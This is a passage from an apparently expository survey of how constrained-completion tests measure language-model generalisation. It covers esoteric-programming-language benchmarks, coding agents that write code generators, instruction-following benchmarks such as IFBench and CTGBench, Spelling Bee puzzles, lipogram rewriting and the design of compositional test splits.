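The generic prompts reveal little about the source of the data. The completion prompt mentions an "alien language" with a simple grammar, and the prediction prompt is only a request for the next element of a sequence. Other prompts describe the structure, either as a three-state machine or as a story. In the story, a house has three rooms with red or green walls, and portals labelled a, b and c lead from room to room.

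With either description, GPT-5 predicted the last output as well as the exhaustive search did. The search isn't perfect because 29 outputs don't always determine the machine. On the completion task, GPT-5 scored 87.5% with the story but 66.0% with the technical description, which was lower than its score with the generic prompt. A low score with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

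Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. GPT-5's results support a narrower conclusion. It could work out an unfamiliar machine, but it did not seem to consider this kind of machine unless the prompt described one. The exhaustive search assumes this kind of machine, but the n-gram programs don't, so GPT-5's low scores with generic prompts still show a weakness in learning from examples.

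The GPT-5 figures come from only 30 machines, and the 95% confidence interval for its 77.9% score runs from 71.6% to 84.0%. The tested version dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

Random sampling also doesn't guarantee that a language is new. Gupta and colleagues count only 78,786 three-state machines, and training data may well describe some of them. Larger machines would solve this problem, because more than $10^{25}$ different machines are possible with ten states and three letters, far too many for any training set to cover. But larger machines would also be harder, making it more difficult to tell whether novelty or complexity caused a failure, so the researchers chose small ones.

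### Familiar symbols with new meanings

In a test with an altered convention, the prompt states the new rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of such tests, each of which changes one assumption of a familiar task. One task is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 35 and 47, one first adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the valid completion is 83 rather than the habitual base-10 answer, 82.

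Some sums come out the same in both bases, such as 24 + 31 = 55, and a model that ignored the new base would get these right. This happens whenever neither pair of digits adds up to more than 8. For two-digit numbers drawn at random, the probability is

$$\frac{45}{81} \times \frac{28}{64} \approx 0.24$$

where the first fraction is for the last digits and the second for the first digits, which can't be zero. The copying baseline is therefore 24% unless the tester leaves such sums out.

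GPT-4 did much worse under the altered conventions than under the usual ones, though often better than chance. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check whether the models had understood the altered conventions, which makes a misread prompt a less likely explanation for the drop.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) kept the rule the same and varied how probable the answer was. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The cipher fully determines the message, so a model that applied it exactly would do equally well on both. A tester who uses only ordinary sentences would therefore overestimate how well a model follows the rule.

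Both studies predate reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 96.7% on random machines, which shows that by 2025 such a model could accurately apply a small set of unfamiliar rules once the prompt stated them. The programming languages in the next test change far more conventions at once.

### Programming languages with little public code

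Sharma and Chopra released *EsoLang-Bench* in March 2026 to test whether models can solve familiar problems in programming languages with very little public code. The benchmark uses five esoteric languages, which people design as experiments or jokes. In one of them, Shakespeare, a program is a play, and its English words have numerical values. A pleasant noun such as "cat" or "rose" is worth 1 and each adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is 4 and "the sum of a big big cat and a rose" is 5.

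The fixed part is a problem together with documentation for the language, and the completion is a program. It is valid if it prints exactly the right output for six test inputs. There are 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels:

- Easy problems take one simple step, such as adding two integers.
- Medium problems combine a few steps, such as finding the Nth Fibonacci number.
- Hard problems need more structure, such as checking whether brackets balance.
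- Extra-hard problems use classical algorithms, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence.

None of these problems is difficult in a common language. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. The unusual part is the pairing of problem and language, much as in a held-out combination.

Sharma and Chopra estimate how rare each language is from the number of public repositories tagged with its name on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Python has 684,596. The last column of the table gives the best score of any of five models with any of five prompting methods:

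| Language | How a program works | Repositories | Python has … times as many | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols move along a row of numbers and change them | 2,028 | 340 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 5,500 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid and can run in four directions | 86 | 8,000 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Functions apply to other functions, without variables | 25 | 27,000 | 1.2 |
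| Shakespeare | Characters in a play do arithmetic | 11 | 62,000 | 2.5 |

The models solved only Easy problems. GPT-5.4 got the top score by solving 9 of the 20 Easy problems in Befunge-98 and no others. Giving the models eight attempts at each problem hardly changed the results.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. By contrast, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% on Pyth, a compressed relative of Python and one of the languages they tested. Sharma and Chopra suggest that these examples helped because the models could draw on their knowledge of Python, which isn't possible in a language organised completely differently.

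Their examples may also have given away some answers. They state that the examples reveal no solutions to test problems, but the examples they list have the same names and numbers as test problems. For Brainfuck, these are printing "Hello World", repeating a line and adding two integers. A model that copied the three programs would score 3 out of 80, or 3.75%, and no model given examples scored higher than that on Brainfuck.

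Three other methods ran the model's program and let the model revise it up to five times. The model saw the test inputs, the expected outputs and its program's outputs. This feedback produced the best scores in the table for Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Having a second model comment on the errors gave no further benefit.

### The same problems with tools

The results changed completely when models could use ordinary programming tools. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order. It could test its programs as often as it liked but had only three submissions per problem, and it never saw the six test inputs. The study left out Unlambda because running its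 programs took too long. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

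The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing the code themselves. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming, and nothing in the instructions suggested it.

Adding two integers in Brainfuck shows why this helps. The program `,>,[<+>-]<.` reads two characters, adds their numerical codes and prints the character with the resulting code. It fails on the input "5 7" because it adds the code for the character 5, which is 53, to the code for the space, which is 32, and prints "U". A correct program has to read numbers of several digits, handle minus signs and turn the sum back into digits, all without named variables. Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

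The researchers banned the generators to find out how much they mattered. On Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The ban also removed the agents' command-line access, so part of the drop may come from losing its other uses. Python was not essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript generators and 79 with Rust generators.

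GPT-5.4 took part in both studies at the same reasoning setting, so a better model can't explain the difference between them. Its results on Brainfuck were:

| Conditions | Problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| Agent writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Agent free to write generators | 79 |
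| Same problems in Python, no tools | 80 |

The steps aren't perfectly controlled. For example, the agents received a different guide to the language, which listed common patterns and mistakes. But the table shows that the same model can appear almost helpless or almost perfect in an unfamiliar language, depending on how it is allowed to work.

Tools helped some models more than others. Haiku stayed near zero on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 however many test runs it had. Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the strongest agents' strategy to weaker models. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to build a generator. When given working Python components for building generators, but no solutions, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, and Haiku only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini therefore seem to have been held back more by being unable to build the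 components than by not thinking to use them.

### Instructions, notation and working space

A low score in an unfamiliar language may mean that the model failed to generalise, but it may also mean that the instructions were incomplete, the notation was hard to write, or the model had too little space to work through the problem. The two studies include controls for each of these other explanations, though some are stronger than others.

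To check the instructions, a co-author of the original benchmark wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation given to the models and an interpreter, a program that runs the code. This shows that the documentation was sufficient for a person who could test code repeatedly, which the models could do only in a limited way or not at all. The material may still have contained errors. The sample solution for Shakespeare contains the line "You are 72", but the follow-up study's guide gives this line as an example of invalid code, since numbers have to be built from nouns and adjectives. The two studies may have used different versions of the language.

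Whitespace is the clearest case of a notation problem. No model solved any Whitespace problem in the original study, and Sharma and Chopra attributed this to the language's rarity. They confirmed that the models' tokenisers, which convert text to and from the units a model works with, could represent a correct program exactly. That doesn't show that the models could write one. Even when told to produce only spaces, tabs and line breaks, they added visible text such as an English introduction. The interpreter rejected these answers, although visible characters have no effect in Whitespace according to the benchmark's own description of the language. (The spaces in an English sentence would probably have ruined the program anyway.)

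With tools, an agent can have a script write the invisible characters, and three of the six agents then solved all 80 problems. Whitespace went from the hardest language to the easiest. The original score of zero therefore reflected the difficulty of typing the program, and is little evidence of whether the models could learn the language. Asking the models to copy out a correct Whitespace program would have been a simple control. The models still scored zero on the prompts with solved examples, which came close to this control if the examples were test problems.

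Working space probably mattered most for Brainfuck. The original study limited each response to 32,000 tokens. A program as long as the one Opus generated for adding two integers could use up much of that limit, and one wrong symbol can break it. A generator is much shorter, and its output never has to pass through the model's response. However, extra space helps only if the model can use it effectively. On the first 20 Brainfuck problems, Opus solved more than Sonnet while producing fewer tokens.

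The Python results also rule out the possibility that the problems themselves were too hard. They don't show whether models did poorly in Brainfuck because it is unfamiliar or because it is difficult, since it would be laborious even for a model trained on a lot of it. Sharma and Chopra describe an experiment that could separate these causes, which is to invent a small language, keep its complexity fixed, and vary how much of it a model sees in training. This would require training models, so it can't be done with the deployed models that the benchmark was built to test.

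### How far scarcity shows novelty

The rarest languages did not have the lowest scores, which suggests that scarcity is not the main cause of the low scores. Whitespace had the lowest score in the original study, although it has more repositories than Befunge-98, Unlambda or Shakespeare. Befunge-98 had the highest score, with only 86 repositories. Sharma and Chopra place Befunge-98 with Brainfuck among the less scarce languages and Whitespace among the scarcer ones, but by their own counts Befunge-98 is scarcer than Whitespace. Five languages are too few to establish a trend, but the differences in score seem to depend more on notation than on rarity.

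Repository counts are also a rough measure of training data. Tagging a repository is optional, and a repository may contain one short program or thousands. The counts also exclude tutorials, encyclopedia articles and forum posts, which may explain a language better than code does. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* put the difference in training data at 1,000 to 100,000 times, while the revised paper says the languages have 340 to over 60,000 times fewer repositories than Python.

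Even the languages with the fewest repositories aren't out-of-distribution in the strict sense of having zero probability. Two thousand repositories are probably enough for a model to learn what Brainfuck's eight symbols do. A Brainfuck program for a particular problem, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence, is much less likely to appear in the training data than Brainfuck itself. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages are rare compared with mainstream ones, not that they are formally new to the models.

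The benchmark's other defence against earlier exposure is that nobody has a commercial reason to train a model on these languages. This defence weakened once the benchmark was public, since a developer might want a better score on it. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026 and every six months after that.

The near-perfect scores with tools depended on knowledge of Brainfuck as well as Python, which the agents know very well. A Python program that generates working Brainfuck has to get every detail of Brainfuck right, including how its loops end and what happens when a number exceeds 255, so an agent that knew only Python could not write it. This counts against the sceptical interpretation that the agents avoided the unfamiliar language by solving the problems in Python. GPT-5.4's 79 problems solved with a generator show how well it could solve problems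 in Brainfuck, while the 29 it solved without one are better evidence of how well it could write the language directly.

By June 2026, the benchmark could measure little further progress. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems in the four languages tested with tools, so these problems can no longer distinguish it from the stronger models released since. They did separate the weaker agents well. The six agents' average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, while their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test based on real Python projects, were all within 6.6 points of each other.

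## Unusual requirements on the form of a text

A tester can ask an ordinary question in ordinary English and make only the form of the answer unusual, as in "Explain gradient descent without using any commas". A Brainfuck program, by contrast, looks unfamiliar in every symbol. The fixed part of such a question test is the question and a property that the answer must have. A short program can usually check the property, and most questions still have many valid answers.

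It is harder to say whether such a request is out-of-distribution. Sentences without commas are common, but long explanations without them are not. Outsiders also rarely know how many similar requests a deployed model was trained on.

### Requirements that models had not practised

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 25 types of checkable requirement, such as length, keywords and letter case. By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to these requirements, so they built IFBench with 58 new ones. One is to use only words whose lengths are prime numbers, and another is to write two statements for every question. Most of IFBench's 300 prompts add such requirements to requests that real users had sent to a chatbot.

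Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers then trained several smaller models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each requirement that a checker passed. The training used IFEval's requirements and 29 further ones written for the purpose. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
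|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench reflects both the novelty of the requirements and their difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging ones. Before training, Tülu scored 45% on IFBench's counting requirements and 7% on those about word choice. Both groups were new, so novelty alone can't explain the gap between them.

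Experiments that change the training and keep the test fixed are more informative. When the researchers left requirements about letter case or format out of the training, accuracy on IFEval barely fell. It fell more when they left out requirements about length or keywords. Training on other requirements therefore seems to teach some skills better than others, although the starting model had probably been trained in many of them already.

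Models did best on both benchmarks after training on prompts that combined up to five or six requirements, although IFEval prompts combine at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Models trained from a pretrained network to write out their reasoning scored about 54% on IFBench, roughly ten points more than the Tülu model in the table, but their IFEval scores were similar or lower.

Only part of this improvement is generalisation to new requirements. One of IFBench's 58 requirements, to include a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, appears almost word for word among the 29 training requirements. Others closely resemble training requirements, such as including ten palindromes instead of one.

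Scores have risen a great deal since. On the results page Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, the highest is 83.3%, from xAI's Grok 4.3. But the requirements and their checkers are public, so developers may have trained on them since. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that three Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although one of them, Opus 4.7, ranked near the top on general ability. It passed on an explanation from Artificial Analysis, which is that most developers put more training into coding and tool use. If that is right, the ranking depends partly on who practised. (*LIFT (2026)*, a newer benchmark, adds requirements on content and requirements that apply to only part of an answer.)

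### Local, global and mixed requirements

*CTGBench* (Weng, Weng and Cheng) sorts requirements by how far ahead a writer has to plan. A writer can meet a local requirement, such as "start every word with A", one word at a time. A global requirement, such as "exactly 20 words", depends on the whole text. A mixed requirement combines the two, as in a film review of 300 characters without the letter "e".

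Language models write from left to right, so Weng and colleagues expected global requirements to be harder. They tested five models on 1,837 prompts, after removing or revising combinations that were impossible or nearly so. The table gives pass rates in per cent. The fourth column is the product of the local and global rates, which is the expected pass rate on mixed prompts if success on one part didn't affect success on the other.

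| Model | Local | Global | Local × global | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 11.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3 | 22.8 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6 | 24.6 | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2 | 45.2 | 34.4 | 25.1 |

For most of the models, scores on the mixed prompts are close to the product or above it, although Weng and colleagues stress how hard these prompts are. Only Opus scored clearly below it. The comparison is rough because the prompts in the three groups differ, but it gives little reason to think that combining requirements adds much difficulty.

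The global scores are low partly because each response was limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room to draft a text, count its characters and correct it. The scores therefore measure how well these models write to a plan at the first attempt. They are weaker evidence of what the same models could do with more working space, which made a large difference in Brainfuck.

Training on successful answers helped mainly with local requirements. It raised the smaller Llama's local score from 41.9% to 61.3% but its global score only from 11.1% to 14.4%. The larger Llama improved on local prompts and got slightly worse on the other two kinds.

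### Words from seven letters

A requirement can also apply to single words. In the New York Times puzzle Spelling Bee, players get seven letters, one of them compulsory, and use only those letters to make words of at least four letters. If the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is compulsory, "wagon" is valid but "along" is not, because it has no W. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 58 of these puzzles to 39 configurations of models from three families. The configurations differ in model size and in how much reasoning they allow.

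None of the final answers contained a word with a forbidden letter. The models had more trouble finding words. The best configuration of GPT-5-mini found 68% of the words the puzzle accepts, and the best Qwen3 configuration found 23%. Precision, the share of proposed words that were accepted, differed much less (89% and 80%). The 89% figure understates GPT-5-mini's precision, since about 65% of its rejected words were real English words that the newspaper's editors had left out.

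The models almost always missed some words that most people found. For "data", "loll" and "acai", 83% to 91% of human players found the word, while 94% to 98% of the models' attempts missed it. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models rely too much on how plausible a string of letters looks, and so miss valid words with unusual spellings.

The comparison is less striking than it sounds, for several reasons:

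- Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, which missed most words of every kind.
- The newspaper offers players hints, including a grid that shows the first letters and lengths of the remaining words.
- The same words keep coming back. An earlier version of the study counted "acai" in seven of the 58 puzzles and "loll" in five, so regular players had probably learned them as puzzle answers.
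- The Qwen3 models ran with a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. It could work against words like "papa" if a model builds them from repeated pieces.

The missed words are still good evidence that a model can fail to produce a word it has learned, even when it can check the word's letters correctly. "Data" is common in training text, but models rarely have to produce it from its letters, without a sentence around it.

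### Sentences that no Bible could contain

*LLM Challenge*, an essay by the writer Gwern, discusses a task in which the difficulty is again finding words rather than checking them. The task, proposed by Kirill Igumenshchev, is to write a sentence containing only words that appear in no translation of the Bible. The trick is to use names for things that didn't exist in antiquity. "Microprocessors overclocked motherboards wirelessly" is a valid answer. "Teenagers livestreamed skateboarding tricks using smartphones" fails because some translation almost certainly contains "using".

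A violation is easy to find by searching Bible texts. Nobody can search every translation ever made to confirm that a word is absent, but no translator would need the word "motherboards". Model outputs sometimes included a justification for breaking the rule, such as that "mining" was acceptable because it referred to cryptocurrency.

Variety was the harder part. Most of the models Gwern tried kept returning to recent technology and brand names, and rarely used food, sport, fictional places or animals. When Gwern asked one of them, o3-pro, for a different kind of sentence, it produced examples from zoology, mathematics, linguistics and chemistry. It therefore had the vocabulary but didn't try it unprompted, much as GPT-5 didn't seem to consider three-state machines until a prompt mentioned one.

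The task was easier for GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, than for o3, which is. Gwern infers that the task mostly requires knowledge of suitable words, with a little reasoning to filter them. The essay's samples are hand-picked and sorted by Gwern's judgement, so it gives no success rates. The samples do show that a pass rate would miss a lack of variety, because a model could score 100% by changing one brand name at a time. A better score would also count how many different kinds of sentence a model produces in, say, 50 attempts.

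### When a small ban ruins the answer

The sentences about motherboards are odd as a set, but each consists of familiar modern words. An unusual requirement doesn't always lead to unusual text, so a model may fail for reasons other than having to write unfamiliar text. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *One Token Away from Collapse*.

Seven instruction-tuned models, which are trained on requests and good answers after pretraining, answered 40 questions normally and again under eight small bans, such as no commas, no bullet points or no use of the word "the". GPT-4o saw both answers and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The ratings fell by 17% for the least affected model and 48% for the most affected. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answer was which, found similar losses in the three models they judged. In a smaller sample, the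 restricted answers contained half of the factual claims in the ordinary ones.

To see whether the models could write full answers under a ban, the researchers had each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer under the ban. Asked how vaccines work, Qwen 2.5 wrote 402 words without restrictions and 55 when told not to use "the". Its rewritten answer had 323 words and kept the original seven steps. Across ten questions and two bans, rewriting restored most of the length for two models and part of it for Qwen.

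The second check asks how improbable the rewritten text is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, token by token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$, given the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The researchers took these probabilities from the base model, which has not been instruction-tuned and whose predictions are closer to the distribution of ordinary text. If full answers under a ban were far outside that distribution, their perplexity should be much higher.

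| Model | Length kept, one pass | Length kept, two passes | Perplexity, ordinary answer | Perplexity, one pass | Perplexity, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

For Llama and Mistral, the full answers under a ban had only 1.15 and 1.51 times the perplexity of ordinary answers. For Qwen the ratio was 2.54, mostly because of the ban on commas, and Qwen also recovered least in two passes. The researchers conclude that the collapse is mainly a planning failure. The models can write the longer text, but a ban in the prompt leads them to start a short answer instead.

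Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 when it was told only not to open with a phrase like "Certainly!". Nothing after the first few words had to be unusual, so unfamiliar text can't explain the shorter answers.

The perplexity check is a limited test of whether a text is OOD, because it averages over tokens, while small differences add up over a long text. Suppose ordinary prose has a comma after one word in 20, independently of the rest. A text of 300 words would then contain no commas with probability $0.95^{300}$, about one in five million. Long texts without commas can therefore be very rare as a class, even if each word in them is easy to predict. The check does show that the base models could continue such a text fairly easily, which is probably what matters for explaining the collapse.

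The base model also scored each answer given only the question, without the instruction, so the result doesn't show whether a question combined with a ban was unfamiliar to the tuned model. Instruction-tuning data may contain few such prompts. If so, novelty would still be part of the cause, but it would be the novelty of the request relative to the last stage of training.

The second prompt in the two-pass method included a request to keep the answer comprehensive, which the one-pass prompt lacked. Some of the recovery may come from that request, and adding it to the one-pass prompt would test this.

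### Base models under the same bans

If instruction tuning causes the collapse, base models should cope with the bans, and on average they did. Under the bans, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 7% for the base version of Qwen and fell by 8% for Llama's and 11% for Mistral's. The ordinary answer won 45% to 59% of comparisons for the base models, compared with 78% to nearly 100% for the tuned versions.

Some losses were larger than the averages. Banning "the" lowered ratings by 23% for Llama's base model and 24% for its tuned version, and by 24% for Mistral's base model and 20% for its tuned version. The base models' losses were less consistent from question to question, but under this ban they were no smaller on average.

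Base models are also not trained to follow instructions, whereas the tuned Llama and Qwen models obeyed the bans about 95% of the time. A base model that ignored a ban would keep its score even if it could not write well without commas, so the comparison makes sense only for answers that obey the ban. Even so, the tuned Qwen lost nearly half of its rating while its base version gained a little, which is hard to explain by the text being improbable under the base model.

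### Letters hidden inside tokens

Some requirements concern letters, which most language models never receive directly. A model may receive "wagon" as a single token that doesn't show its five letters, so it has to learn the spelling from other evidence, such as texts in which the word is spelled out or split into several tokens.

Language models learn how their tokens are spelled unevenly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward (2025)* examined models with about seven billion parameters because those with around three billion couldn't spell out single tokens accurately enough to study. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information? (2026)*, a probe for the letters inside tokens was right 75% of the time for tokens that begin a word and 86% for tokens that continue one, probably because English spelling limits which letters can follow the earlier part of a word, and a first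 token has nothing before it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling (2026)* added spelling information to the tokens and improved models on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

A low score on "write exactly 150 characters" or "use only words of prime length" may occur because the model lacks information about letters. A tester can check this by asking the model to spell the same words and count their letters. The requirement is a fair test of generalisation only if the model passes this check. Requirements about whole words or sentences are less affected by this problem.

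For Spelling Bee, Tuck and Verma found that tokeniser design doesn't explain why larger models in a family did better. It could still contribute to the differences between families or to the low scores overall. The models used no forbidden letters, so they knew the letters of the words they wrote. But listing the letters in a word is easier than finding every word that fits seven letters, and tokens may be poorly suited to finding words by their letters.

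Tokens also complicate attempts to enforce a rule. A filter can guarantee an answer without "e" by removing every token that contains the letter before the model chooses. But if every word must have at least six letters, a filter that checks each token separately would reject a long word whose first token is short. *Most Language Models can be Poets too (2023)* warns that many of its filters block rare words for similar reasons. Training is less reliable than filtering, since models trained on books written without "e" still used the letter occasionally.

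### Scoring the rule and the answer separately

Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Gatsby without the 'E'*, rewrote *The Great Gatsby* without that letter. Their simplest method deletes every "e" from the text. The opening then begins "In my youngr and mor vulnrabl yars", which breaks no rule and is barely readable. A rule checker gives it the same perfect score as their best method, which uses Llama 3:

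| Version | Words containing "e" | Similarity to the original | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original novel | 37.5% | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Every "e" deleted | 0% | 0.61 | 29.3 |
| Rewritten by Llama 3 | 0% | 0.71 | 1.1 |

Neither the grammar error count nor the similarity score is enough by itself to measure quality. Llama 3's version has slightly fewer grammar errors than Fitzgerald's, but it changes the meaning. The father's piece of advice, which the narrator of the novel has been turning over ever since, becomes "a lot of wisdom to pass on to his son". Yet this version's similarity score is only 0.10 higher than that of the version with missing letters.

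The opposite error is just as common. In CTGBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a sentence in which every word ends in "-ly", and produced "Yearly supply naturally flows slowly, steadily, orderly, downwardly", where "flows" breaks the rule. Answers that failed still averaged 2.42 out of 3 for coherence, against 2.90 for those that passed, so a judge who looked only at fluency would miss most of the failures.

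The measured loss in quality also depends on how the judge sees the answers. When a model judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' bans seemed to lower quality by only 3.5%. When the same judge saw each answer next to the unrestricted one, the loss was 23.4%. A short answer can look good until the judge sees what it left out, so quality scores for restricted text are much more informative when the judge also has the same model's unrestricted answer.

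Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu by rewarding it only for following the rule, which lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. When they added a reward for quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30, only about five points above its level before training.

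## Which constraints make a test informative

A good score on a constrained-completion test is evidence of generalisation only if a model that doesn't generalise would probably score badly. A bad score is evidence against generalisation only if a model that does generalise would probably score well. Two probabilities therefore matter:

$$\Pr(\text{valid completion} \mid \text{model generalises}) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(\text{valid completion} \mid \text{model does not generalise})$$

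A test is uninformative if a model that has generalised the rule and a model that hasn't are almost equally likely to pass, whether both probabilities are high or low. Strings whose a's and b's already balance make the model that hasn't generalised more likely to pass, because it can stop at once. The invisible characters of the Whitespace programming language make the model that has generalised less likely to pass.

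Madras and Zemel describe a general method that accepts any yes-or-no rule for picking out unusual examples, so it does not specify which rules are worth using.

### Six conditions and a small grid

The cases in the earlier sections suggest six conditions:

- The parts are familiar. T5 made many errors on invented words in COGS even when the words kept their familiar role, so its errors in the new role were hard to interpret.
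- The arrangement of the parts is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues held out sets of four objects, but every pair of objects had already appeared together in training.
- The training data and a stated standard settle what is valid. Guo and Liu removed a third of their cellular automaton sequences because the visible frames did not determine the continuation.
- Copying would fail, as Gray proved for similarity methods and the withheld entry of Rule 150.
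- The model succeeds in-distribution. The Transformers that couldn't reliably produce an even number of a's on ordinary prompts had no rule to extend to unusual ones.
- The tester can vary the difficulty. Jeong and colleagues held out between 10 and 80 of their 100 pairs, which revealed a steady decline where a single split would have given one number.

A small example meets all six. Suppose a tester trains an image generator on four shapes and four colours but holds out the pairs on the diagonal:

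| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Test | Train | Train | Train |
| Square | Train | Test | Train | Train |
| Triangle | Train | Train | Test | Train |
| Star | Train | Train | Train | Test |

A request for a red circle has no exact match in the training set. A generator that copies an image sharing one requested attribute might return a blue circle or a red star, getting 50% of the attributes right and 0% of the pairs. A generator that picks a shape and a colour at random gets 25% of the attributes and 6.25% of the pairs. Averaging over attributes would therefore put the copier at twice the chance baseline, although it has recombined nothing. Scoring whole pairs avoids this mistake.

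### A colour that never appeared

Suppose the tester asks for a purple circle, and the training set contained no purple. If the generator receives colours as arbitrary labels, nothing in its training connects the label "purple" with any particular pixels. Even a model that has perfectly separated shape from colour can only guess, so the test doesn't measure anything the model could have learned.

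*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) tests models that identify the attributes of an image. The difficulty of each test depends on $c$, the minimum number of attributes that a test image may share with its closest training image. With three attributes, $c = 3$ is an ordinary in-distribution test, $c = 2$ and $c = 1$ require new combinations, and $c = 0$ includes attribute values absent from training. In more than 5,000 training runs on six datasets, almost every model was perfect in-distribution and none generalised properly at $c = 0$. Between these two levels, accuracy usually rose with $c$.

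The failures at $c = 0$ are weak evidence about generalisation. Training never rewards a classifier for choosing a label that isn't used in the training data, so a score near zero was almost inevitable. The intermediate values of $c$ are much more useful, since every part appeared in training and only the amount of recombination changed.

An unseen value on a numerical scale is different, because a model can learn how the scale works from other values. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models to estimate properties such as an object's size. In one kind of test, the training images showed small and medium-sized objects and the test images showed large ones. The models tended to give a value from the trained range, much as Kang and colleagues' video generators pulled unfamiliar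 speeds towards familiar ones. When only one property was unfamiliar, Schott and colleagues' models still estimated the others fairly accurately. The failure on large objects is informative because a model that had learned to measure size could have given the right answer.

### Measuring familiar parts and new combinations

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned the requirement of familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations into a number. Let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

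$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The divergence between two sets is 0 when each item has the same share in both and 1 when the sets have no item in common. It is calculated once for single elements, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and once for combinations of elements, with $\alpha = 0.1$. A good split has low element divergence and high combination divergence.

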